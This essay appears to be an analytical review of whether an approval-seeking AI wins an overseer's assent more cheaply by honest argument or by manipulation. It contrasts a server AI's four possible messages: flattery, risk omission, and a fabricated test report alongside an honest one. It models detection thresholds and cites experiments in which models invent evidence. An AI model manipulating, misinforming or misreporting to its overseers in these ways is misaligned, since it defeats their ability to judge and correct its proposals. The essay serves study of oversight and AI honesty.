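# Honest Argument or Manipulation: Which Wins an AI Overseer's Approval More Cheaply?

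## An AI that needs approval and is indifferent to how it gets it

Many AI systems need approval, either before they act or in order to collect a reward. A coding agent proposes a change to a program, and a person accepts or rejects it. A language model in training writes an answer, and a human rater or a second model scores it. The overseer is the person or system whose approval the AI needs, and assent is that approval, whatever produced it. An engineer who signs off on a change gives assent whether she spent an hour reading the documentation or was reassured by a forged test report.

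This kind of oversight protects people only to the extent that the overseer's approval depends on the merits of the proposal. An AI can seek approval by explaining its proposal accurately or by influencing the overseer in other ways, and there is no general reason to expect accurate explanation to be easier.

Suppose an AI system runs a company's servers and proposes a change to the database. The database now writes each customer order to disk before confirming it. After the change, it would confirm each order first and write it to disk a second later. This would make the site noticeably faster, but a power cut could wipe out the last second of orders. An engineer has to approve the change, and the system could send her any of four messages. It could explain the change, including the risk of losing orders. It could mention only the faster site and say nothing false. It could tell her that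 nobody in the company understands databases as well as she does, and that a quick yes from her would settle the matter. Or it could claim that it ran a power-cut test and lost no orders, when it never ran the test.

### Approval as an instrument

The system needs the engineer's approval only for what it leads to. If the system is already at work in the company, approval lets the change go live and the site reach its speed target. If it is still in training, approval triggers the reward. Either way, the message gets that result by affecting the engineer's mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes such situations with causal diagrams, which show what affects what. A system has an incentive to control something whenever a path leads from its actions, through that thing, to whatever it is optimizing. This definition doesn't distinguish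 between the four messages, because all of them, including the honest one, work through what the engineer believes or feels.

Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may not act on an incentive, for example because it has seen too little data or because training settled on a mediocre strategy. They attribute intent to a system only when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective, and they do not mean this as a claim about a machine's mind or moral status. They also note that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so.

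An optimizer indifferent to means chooses actions only by how well they achieve its goal. When it needs the engineer's approval, it sends whichever message gets the most approval for the effort.

A malicious system would want to deceive or harm the engineer, and would pass up an accurate explanation to do so even where that explanation would have won approval sooner. An indifferent system has no preference for deception, so if accuracy is the easiest way to get approval, it will be accurate every time. The philosopher Klenk (2024) makes a similar point about human fraud in *Rethinking Manipulation*: few people deceive for the sake of deceiving, and the ordinary fraudster wants the money and uses a fake message because it works.

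A system can be indifferent to how it gets approval without anyone intending to manipulate. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes a website owner who uses software to test several page designs on visitors and automatically keep the most successful one. That design may well contain a dark pattern, a feature that traps or misleads users, even though the owner only wanted more sales. Training a model on approval works in much the same way. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system optimized on human feedback could learn to manipulate the people giving the feedback, even if no designer intended it.

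If the system were malicious, preventing the forged test report would require changing its goals. But whether an indifferent optimizer argues honestly or manipulates depends on how hard it is to win approval each way, and the overseer has some influence over that.

### Hidden influence

Honest argument is influence that gives the overseer accurate and relevant reasons, including those against the proposal. The first of the four messages qualifies because the lost orders are in it. Manipulation is harder to pin down. A serviceable first definition is influence that the sender chooses because it works and not because it shows the overseer good reasons, but philosophers disagree about what the essential ingredient is, and the disagreement changes which of the four messages count. (The invented test is manipulation on everyone's account. The trouble is with the other three.)

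Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, hold that manipulation is at its core hidden influence. Their later paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that the manipulator targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Influence counts as hidden only if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. If she sees through it, the manipulator has tried to manipulate her and failed.

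Defining manipulation as hidden influence has two attractions. It matches the ordinary picture of somebody pulling strings behind a curtain, and it separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, thinks the second advantage is more important. If the target sees the influence and goes along willingly, it's unclear what was wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it seems to be coercion.

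He still rejects the account, and his first counterexample, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous, and he spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she ought to. Janice can see what he is doing and why, but it still works, and she cancels. An AI could use the same tactic on the engineer: "The support team has worked three weekends because of this slow site, and they are all waiting for you." She may recognise the tactic immediately and still approve, because she doesn't want to make them work a fourth.

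A defender could say that manipulation requires hiding the intention, not the influence. Robert Noggle answers this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) with the example of a teenager nagging for a new phone, whose intention is obvious. The intention of an AI that files a request for approval is just as obvious.

Klenk has a further objection that doesn't rely on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, then whether the system manipulated the engineer depends on how alert she was. The same flattery would be manipulation if she missed it but not if she noticed it, when the answer should depend on the system rather than on her. This view also suggests the wrong remedy, since training targets to spot manipulation could then abolish it without changing the manipulators' behavior. Defining manipulation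 as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid the dependence on the engineer's alertness, but Susser and his co-authors explicitly decline to do this, and the guilt trip would still be a counterexample.

### Influence that bypasses or corrupts reasoning

A second group of accounts defines manipulation by its effect on the target's thinking. The strictest version counts influence as manipulation only if it bypasses reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Noggle objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this is too strict, because charm, exaggeration and guilt trips all leave the target deliberating. The engineer who reads only about the faster site likewise reasons competently, but from defective information.

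Loosening the definition of manipulation to cover any non-rational influence makes it too broad. Graphic pictures of lungs damaged by smoking appeal to emotion and may give no new information, but they aren't obviously manipulative, and neither is dressing well for an interview.

The versions on which manipulation makes reasoning go worse are more promising. In Noggle's 1996 version, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet, and the manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if too much of it goes to something that matters less for the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. This version classifies the server messages rather well. The invented test produces a false belief, the speed-only message fixes the engineer's attention on speed, and the flattery gives her confidence unrelated to power cuts.

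It also helps answer the common excuse that some framing is unavoidable. The system has to mention either the speed or the lost orders first, just as a surgeon has to say either that 90 per cent of patients survive or that 10 per cent die. Noggle compares this to riding a crowded underground train, where a passenger can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. Similarly, the system has to put something first, but it can avoid choosing the order for its power to distort.

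Pressure is hard to classify as manipulation if manipulation requires a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Suppose the system resubmits the same accurate request every ten minutes until the engineer gives in. She has neither, and only wants to be left alone. Noggle's more recent proposal, from 2025, treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake, so it would cover her giving in. He concedes that it remains to be seen whether this will convince. It is also unclear whose reasons, or which kind of reasons, the influence is supposed to interfere with. An engineer who wants to go home has a perfectly good reason of her own to say yes quickly, though the company doesn't share it.

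The philosopher Moti Gorin (2014) raises a more basic objection in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* He argues that a manipulator who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. To make himself believable, he spends those months giving sensible advice, making sound arguments and criticising liars. Then he has to leave the country, and he never tells the lie. In another case, a candidate who cares only about global warming knows she cannot win on that issue, so she adopts whatever other policies poll best, argues for them persuasively and is elected. Gorin adds that we may suppose these policies were also the correct ones. He thinks the friend and the voters were manipulated, even though they reasoned well from good reasons. If he is right, an account of manipulation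 based only on damage to the target's reasoning is incomplete.

### Influence not chosen to reveal reasons

Klenk's own account looks instead at the sender. *(Online) Manipulation* says that someone acts manipulatively when he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for it. Roughly, his attitude is that he would have picked this method even if it had shown her no reasons. Klenk first called this carelessness but later preferred "indifference", because manipulators often plan with great care and are careless only about whether their method reveals reasons.

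An AI can have good reasons for what it proposes and still not care whether it reveals them. A parent may be right that a child should put on a coat, and still use whatever method gets the child to do it. Likewise, the server system might have excellent reasons to think the company would gain from the database change. If it flatters the engineer because flattery is quicker than explaining those reasons, it manipulates her into a good decision.

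The account also doesn't require a machine to have intentions. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk interprets it functionally, asking whether the system produces an output because that output reveals reasons. A video recommender that selects clips because they hold attention fails this test, whatever the company intended. The account therefore suits trained systems. It is also easier to apply than the hidden-influence account when the overseer is itself a model, since it is hard to interpret what a model's "awareness" would mean.

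On Klenk's account, an optimizer indifferent to means can manipulate the engineer in the server case even by telling her the truth. It chooses whichever message is most likely to win her approval. If it sends the full explanation, including the lost orders, because she responds best to full explanations, its aim in choosing that message was not to reveal reasons to her, so it is manipulating her. Klenk accepts this. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he discusses a politician who argues rationally only because she thinks rational argument will win the election, and finds that she still seems to be acting manipulatively.

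Klenk's account may seem to count too much as manipulation. He admits that it would include most selling, and answers that "manipulation" should be a neutral description, so that calling something manipulative leaves open whether it was wrong. That seems fair for selling, but it helps less with AI. He concedes in the 2024 paper on generative AI that such systems might be *necessarily* manipulative, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

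His suggested test for indifference compares what the system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. When honesty happens to be the best way to win approval, the two texts are the same, so the test can't detect indifference. One would have to vary the circumstances, for instance by giving the system a less careful engineer, and see whether the message still mentions the lost orders.

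### Message and motive

One could defend the truthful but indifferent system by pointing out that the engineer knows about the lost orders, can weigh them against the faster site, and, if she approves, does so for relevant reasons. Gorin's own cases lend this defence some support, since he grants that the friend had good reason to trust and that the voters acted on good reasons. But he also says that the friend, on finding the plan in a journal a year later, could reasonably judge that he had been manipulated all along. Both judgements seem right because they answer different questions. The engineer can decide well today if the message gives her the relevant facts, but whether she can rely on tomorrow's message depends on why the system sent this one.

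As Klenk uses the term, everything an indifferent optimizer sends is manipulation, which leaves no honest argument to compare it with. From here on, therefore, "honest argument" and "manipulation" describe messages, and motive is a separate question. A message that gives the engineer accurate and relevant reasons, including the ones against, is honest argument even when an indifferent optimizer sends it. A message is manipulation when it is built to win her assent by something other than good reasons.

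The border between honest argument and manipulation is not sharp. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book Noggle discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that it never could be, because influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees and no single feature decides which ones count. Of the four messages, the speed-only one and the flattering one are the most likely to cause disagreement, and the system could still use both if it were forbidden to lie.

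Motive matters again when circumstances change. If a system mentioned the lost orders because this engineer would have found out anyway, that gives her no reason to expect the same when she is too tired to check.

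## How the costs of the two routes are compared

An indifferent optimizer chooses among the server messages by weighing the effort and trouble each one involves against what it is likely to gain. Besides writing the message, the system has to find something to say and get the engineer to read it. A false message can also cause it more trouble later, when she asks questions or discovers the truth.

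### What each route costs

To explain the database change honestly, the system must work out what the change does, including what happens to orders in a power cut, and put the answer in terms the engineer can follow. To manipulate her, it needs to know less about databases and more about her, such as whether flattery works on her or which figures she never checks.

According to *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a randomized trial in which people debated either an AI or another person, personalized persuasion was hard to scale because of the cost of profiling people and writing messages to suit them. Language models make personalization cheap. An overseer may be easier to profile than most people, since the AI can often look up what she has approved and rejected.

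Honest argument can also take a lot of computation when the other side can complicate the question. In AI debate, two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses a known weakness of such debates. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for anyone to settle. The honest opponent may know that there is a flaw somewhere but be unable to find it, so a dishonest strategy that takes little computation forces the honest side to attempt an intractable problem.

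The proposed remedy is to have the honest side assign a probability to each subclaim rather than find the flaw. The other debater must then show that one of those probabilities is wrong in a specific direction. This lets the honest side beat a dishonest opponent, on average, with comparable computing effort. The protocol also rejects correct arguments that depend on very small changes in the probabilities. The server system has no opponent, but its request could create a similar imbalance, because a long technical case is probably easier to write with a hidden flaw than without one.

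An AI that already has an overseer spends little on delivering a message, whether it is honest or manipulative. The engineer, for example, reads requests as part of her job. Political campaigns have to pay to reach voters, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that this is the main expense in persuading them. The computing for one chatbot conversation cost about $0.05, but the advertising needed to get a voter into the chat raised the total to $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per vote. This assumes that the conversations would work as well in real life as in the survey experiments.

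A false story also takes work to keep consistent. If the system invents a power-cut test, its later answers about the date, the hardware and the logs must all fit the invention. An honest account takes much less of this work because the facts already fit together.

Some evidence suggests that language models' deceptive choices are less stable than their honest ones. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Rewording the dilemma or sampling a new answer changed deceptive choices to honest ones much more often than the reverse. When the researchers checked the model's choice after each sentence of its reasoning, runs of deceptive choices were also shorter than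 runs of honest ones. However, these tests measure the stability of a model's recommendation, and don't test whether it can keep a false story consistent through a week of questions.

The remaining cost is what the system loses if the engineer catches it. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives several reasons why misrepresentation is costly. They include penalties after a check, as in random tax audits, the work of falsification, such as the time a manager spends "cooking the numbers", and the aversion to lying itself that experiments find in people. In his model, the cost of a lie rises faster and faster with its size. If the same holds for the server system, understating the possible loss as half a second of orders would cost it much less than claiming that there is none.

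An optimizer indifferent to means has, by definition, no aversion to lying, but current models may have something like one. Yuan and colleagues found that models asked to choose immediately favoured honesty in about 80 per cent of cases, even though it carried a disadvantage. The probability of honesty tended to fall as the disadvantage grew.

The expected penalty also depends on what the overseer penalizes. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a sender whose payoff is reduced separately for departing from the literal truth and for leaving the listener with a wrong belief. The message that mentions only the faster site would avoid a penalty for false statements but not one for misleading the engineer.

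An overseer that penalizes falsehood as heavily as possible may learn less as a result. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, the available language never matches the facts exactly. Their example is a résumé, where grades and job titles are an imperfect guide to ability. A heavier penalty for literal untruth reduces exaggeration, but it also ties the sender more closely to those imperfect measures, so the listener learns less. A heavier penalty for deception makes the message more informative but allows more exaggeration of a predictable kind, which the listener can correct for.

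### Effort in training and effort in each conversation

A model that has learned to flatter doesn't have to learn it again for each engineer. If learning to manipulate takes F units of effort and each of N manipulative messages takes another e units, the average effort per message is F/N + e. With F at 1,000 and e at 4, the average is 5 units over 1,000 messages but 104 over ten. Manipulation could therefore be worth learning for a system that needs approval all day but not for one that rarely needs it.

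Learning to persuade may not require a large model. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train language models to change another model's opinion. The reward was how far the listener's final stance had moved in the persuader's favour. Even a small model, with about three billion parameters, became about as persuasive as large ones, and the gains carried over to kinds of listener it had not trained against. However, the listeners in training were models, and the setting centred on choosing what to reveal, so the result is only weak evidence of how easily a model could learn to lie to a person.

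Training also helps with honest explanation, since a model can learn once to write clearly. But the facts differ between proposals, so the system has to establish them each time. Flattery requires no facts about the proposal, so the same line would work for a database change and a new firewall. An invented test falls somewhere in between, because it has to fit the proposal but doesn't have to be true.

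The developer pays for training, but the system may face no penalty for its effort. Effort affects the system's choice only if its objective penalises effort or its limits restrict it, for example through a penalty on long answers or a cap on computing time. The difficulty of learning each behaviour also affects which one training is likely to produce.

The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a problem where this comparison matters. A model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and it may have information that someone has tampered with them. The problem is how to train the model to report that information. Training might produce a "direct translator", which reports what the model has worked out, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude.

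ARC's *ELK prize results* considers the case where the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. A simpler program is generally easier for training to find, and a faster one takes less compute to run, so honest reporting would be at a disadvantage both in training and in use. ARC argues that in this case even a simulator disguised to defeat certain tests for simulators would still be simpler and faster than the translator.

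Effort in one conversation can also help a system in a later one. Carroll and colleagues point out that optimizing over a longer period gives a system more chances to manipulate. A recommender can't addict a user in a single step, but it might over many. The server system could similarly flatter the engineer for a month before it needs anything from her.

### The argument from inclusion

A short argument seems to settle the comparison in favour of manipulation. Honest messages are a subset of all messages. A system that is free to send anything can still send the best honest message, and will do so if nothing beats it. So the best message overall must be at least as likely to win approval as the best honest one. If H is the set of honest messages, M the set of all messages, and a(m) the chance that message m wins approval, then

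max a(m) over M ≥ max a(m) over H.

This is correct, but it allows for a tie, since the full explanation may be the message that persuades this engineer best. Finding out how often that happens requires experiments on persuasion.

An AI system gains less from being free to lie when its overseer has fewer weaknesses to exploit. Franke and van Rooij (2015), in *Strategies of Persuasion, Manipulation and Propaganda*, review game-theoretic models in which an ideally rational listener usually sees through attempts to mislead them. They conclude that successful manipulation must exploit a weakness in the listener, such as a cognitive bias or a failure to consider that the sender might have a motive to mislead.

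*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a debate protocol designed so that honesty does at least as well as any other strategy. A debater defending a correct claim can always win honestly, whatever the opponent does, and a debater attacking an incorrect claim can win honestly with overwhelming probability. In the earlier protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the attacker's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on what the dishonest side does. These are theorems about idealized debates, so they show that honesty can do as well as manipulation, but not that it is likely to when an engineer reads a request at work.

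The inclusion argument also leaves out the effort of finding a message. A larger set of messages takes longer to search, and finding the most persuasive lie may take more effort than it is worth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) accounts for effort by requiring that an honest debater with limited computing time can win against a dishonest one with unlimited time. The paper presents this as formalizing the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying. The inclusion argument leaves out penalties too. Reporting the invented test might be the most likely way to win approval and still be a bad choice if the engineer is likely to ask for the logs.

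A less obvious weakness of the argument is the assumption that the engineer responds to an honest message in the same way whether or not the system could have lied. If she knows that it could have, she may reasonably trust what it tells her less.

Suppose that four in ten proposals are sound, that the system wants all of them approved, and that a wrong approval is as bad for the company as a wrong rejection. If the system can call any proposal sound, it will call them all sound. Its word then tells the engineer nothing, and she does best to reject everything. If she knows that it can make only true statements, it can vouch for the sound proposals and she can approve those. Being unable to lie has raised its approval rate from zero to 40 per cent. (Franke and van Rooij analyse a game with the same structure.)

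When six in ten proposals are sound, restricting the system to true statements can hurt it. An engineer who learns nothing from the system does best to approve every proposal, whereas true statements might reveal which four to reject. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, make the general point that this restriction can help or hurt a sender, depending on what the two parties want. Kartik's model has a milder version of the same effect. Senders almost always exaggerate and listeners correct for it, so a sender who told the plain truth would leave the listener with too low an estimate.

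The inclusion argument therefore applies to a system deciding what to send an engineer whose expectations are already settled. It doesn't show that a system gains from having the ability to lie.

### Net value

To include effort and penalties, the comparison needs a common unit. Let a be the chance that a message wins approval, V the value of approval to the system, c the effort, d the chance that the engineer detects manipulation, and L the loss to the system if she does. Then

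net value = aV − c − dL.

For an honest message, d is zero unless the engineer mistakes the message for a trick. The chance of approval depends partly on how much effort she puts into reading. In the formula, the system keeps V even if she later discovers a trick, so if she can reverse the change, L has to include the lost V. L may also include lost future approvals if the two will deal with each other again.

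The following numbers are illustrative. Let V be 100 and L be 200. Say the database change is sound if the company can recover any lost orders from its payment provider, and unsound if it can't.

| Proposal | Message | a | c | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Honest argument | 0.80 | 10 | 70 |
| Sound | Manipulation | 0.85 | 5 | 80 − 200d |
| Unsound | Honest argument | 0.10 | 10 | 0 |
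| Unsound | Manipulation | 0.60 | 5 | 55 − 200d |

If the change is sound, manipulation has an advantage of only 10 before counting the risk of detection. Half of that comes from the slightly higher chance of approval and half from the saved effort. Honest argument is the better route once d, the probability of detection, exceeds 0.05.

If the change is unsound, an honest explanation mostly gives the engineer reasons to refuse, and its net value is zero, the same as not asking. Manipulation now has an advantage of 55, nearly all of it from the higher chance of approval, and it has the higher net value as long as d is below 0.275.

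At detection rates between those two thresholds, the system explains sound proposals honestly and manipulates the engineer about unsound ones. At a rate of 0.1, for example, honesty scores 70 and manipulation 60 on the sound proposal, while honesty scores 0 and manipulation 35 on the unsound one. The engineer can therefore learn little about how the system will present an unsound proposal from a long record of honest explanations of sound ones. To deter manipulation about the unsound proposal at the same detection rate, she would have to raise L from 200 to more than 550.

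Current models don't seem to follow the formula closely. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents with an incentive to deceive. The customers' initial trust strongly affected whether lies succeeded and whether customers detected them, but it had little effect on how often the agents lied. An optimizer that could tell how trusting a customer was should have adjusted how often it lied, since trust changed both a and d.

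*DecepEval* (2026) compared several conditions that might lead models to report deceptively. In its tool-use tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. In the formula, gaining 100 through approval has the same value as avoiding a loss of 100, so the two should have the same effect. The models may have responded more strongly to gains than to losses, or the gains on offer may have been larger.

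### Approval per unit of effort

Another measure is the chance of approval divided by the effort. For the sound proposal, this is 0.8/10 = 0.08 for honest argument and 0.85/5 = 0.17 for manipulation. Manipulation looks about twice as good by this measure, however likely the engineer is to detect it, whereas net value favours honesty once d exceeds 0.05. The campaign estimate of $74 per vote inverts the ratio, dividing spending by votes, and likewise leaves out any later loss from voters who feel tricked.

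Net value is the right measure when the system has one proposal to get approved and enough effort available for either message. The lower-effort message saves 5 units, but the system can get only their ordinary value from using them elsewhere, so the saving can't justify much risk.

Approval per unit of effort matters when the system has more proposals waiting than it has effort to prepare. With 100 units of effort, it could send 10 honest explanations and expect 8 approvals, or send 20 manipulative messages and expect 17. This comparison leaves out the penalty for detection.

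If detection carries a penalty, the system should compare (aV − dL)/c, the expected return per unit of effort. This is 8 for honest argument and 17 − 40d for manipulation, so the system would now choose manipulation until d reaches 0.225 instead of 0.05. At a detection rate of 0.1, a system with a single sound proposal would explain it honestly, but with a backlog of equally sound proposals it would manipulate the engineer. In that case, the company could make the system more honest just by giving it enough computing time to clear the backlog.

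## What experiments show about the persuasive power of truth and falsehood

The inclusion argument does not show how often the best honest message is also the most persuasive one. That depends on how much persuasive power a system loses when it stops using falsehoods. The closest experiments measure how far an AI can sway quiz takers, people unsure about a conspiracy theory, and British adults considering political issues. None of these people was acting as an overseer, so the results apply to overseers only by analogy.

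### Facts in bulk

AI seems to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

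Each model argued in one of eight styles, assigned at random. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Language models have made personalization easy, but on this evidence the server system would probably gain more from facts about databases, or claims that look like facts, than from a profile of the engineer.

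The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions. This is a correlation, and conditions that produce more claims may differ in other ways too, but it held across changes of model, prompt and training.

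These results do not so far favour lying, since a system with good reasons could give many of them. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Inaccurate claims therefore rose from about two per conversation to nine or ten.

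Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source persuaders, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The loss of accuracy was small, but it occurred even though the reward model was not instructed to favour inaccuracy. Training the same persuaders to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and did not detectably raise persuasion.

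Inaccurate claims seem more likely to be a by-product of making many claims than the reason people are persuaded. When researchers instructed Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-source model, to use made-up information, it was 0.73 points less persuasive than under the ordinary information prompt, a difference well within chance. This test is limited, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Across all conditions, a larger number of inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Both results fit the explanation that a model that has to produce 25 facts in one short conversation runs out of facts it can state reliably.

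If listeners respond equally to true and false claims, checking claims takes effort and wins no extra approval. An optimizer that pursues approval by any means will therefore skip the checking unless the overseer penalizes errors, but it has no reason to prefer false claims.

### Holding an AI to human speed

If an AI persuades through volume, it should have an advantage over even very good human arguers, but lose it when it has to write as slowly as they do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose which policies to argue for, spent about eight hours on paid research, and earned bonuses for doing well against the AI. The AI still moved opinions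 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Forty-three of these debaters returned to spend about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI remained 4.1 points more persuasive.

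The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Without these limits, it had written 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. With them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

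The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The number of claims doesn't seem to fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made between four and five per conversation after coaching. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and persuaded people no better. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why claims help. Each one may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener. People may also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

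That last possibility would be the most worrying for an overseer, since a system can add claims without improving its argument. Listeners in the debater experiments were also poor at judging whether claims were accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

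The server system can therefore write a request with forty facts about the database almost as easily as one with four. This helps honest argument a good deal. An engineer might need an afternoon to find out how the payment provider stores orders, how often the building loses power and what other companies have done, while the system can tell her in a minute. A human colleague with a sound proposal might not bother to make the full case, but the system can do so with little effort.

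However, the same abundance makes errors harder to find. Suppose that three of the forty facts are wrong and the engineer has time to check five, chosen at random. Her chance of finding at least one error is about one in three. If the request had contained only four facts, she could have checked them all. This can happen without any planning by the system, as long as it produces facts faster than she can check them.

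### The same persuader on true and false cases

The political experiments can't show whether it is easier for an AI to argue for the truth, because policies are neither true nor false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that made this comparison with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. If the rating was between 25 and 75, a language model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. An automated fact check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and only 2 per cent as true, so the model that argued against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

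In Study 1 the persuader was a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and its prompt allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could have been due to chance. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, but the safeguards made little difference, and it tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was instructed to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. Neither study found a truth advantage, the extra persuasion a speaker achieves when arguing for a true position.

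One participant in Study 2 thought there was about an even chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed with the theory and made up evidence for it. The participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99, and by the end of the conversation the participant was calling on people to stand up to those in power.

The two effects were also distributed differently, which the averages don't show. In Study 1, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory tended to make many people a little more open to it, while debunking it led a smaller number to give it up almost completely. The scale may explain some of this difference, because participants started at 55 on average, so more of them had 40 points to lose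 than to gain.

If the difference is real, it matters for approval, because an overseer usually approves only when her confidence passes a threshold. An engineer who is 55 per cent confident that a database change is safe, and who approves only at 95, needs to move by 40 points. On the Study 1 figures, that would happen more than twice as often when the persuader was arguing for something true. An engineer who approves at 60 per cent needs to move by only 5 points, and a false case would then be at much less of a disadvantage, or none. This extrapolates from experiments on conspiracy theories to decisions about databases, but it suggests that a demanding standard of approval favours honest argument even if the overseer is no better at spotting lies.

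Participants in Study 1 also rated the arguments of the AI that misled them as stronger than those of the debunking AI (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale), and they said it had told them more that was new. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have found the promoting AI more agreeable because they had picked theories they already found partly credible, which the debunking AI had to contradict. The ratings were less consistent in later studies, and when the researchers pooled all four studies, using only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the debunking AI scored higher. Even so, an engineer's sense that a request is well argued is not much evidence that its claims are true.

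A quiz gives a cleaner test because its questions have correct answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person who could earn money by persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy and knew the advice might not be helpful.

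Quiz takers went along with Claude 88.6 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong one. These rates overstate the persuasive advantage of truth, because people who took the quiz alone already chose the right answer 70.2 per cent of the time. Against that baseline, truthful advice from Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and deceptive advice lowered it by 15.1, but the difference in size was not statistically significant. For human persuaders, both effects were 7.8 points.

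Truthful advice had a larger effect than deceptive advice when each is measured against the answers it could change. Truthful advice could help only with the 29.8 per cent of answers that would otherwise have been wrong, and it raised accuracy by 12.2 points, or about 41 per cent of those answers. Deceptive advice could spoil any of the 70.2 per cent that would otherwise have been right, and it lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, or about 22 per cent of those. When Liu and colleagues left out the 12 easiest questions, the gain from truthful advice grew to 15.3 points and the loss from deceptive advice shrank to 10.9.

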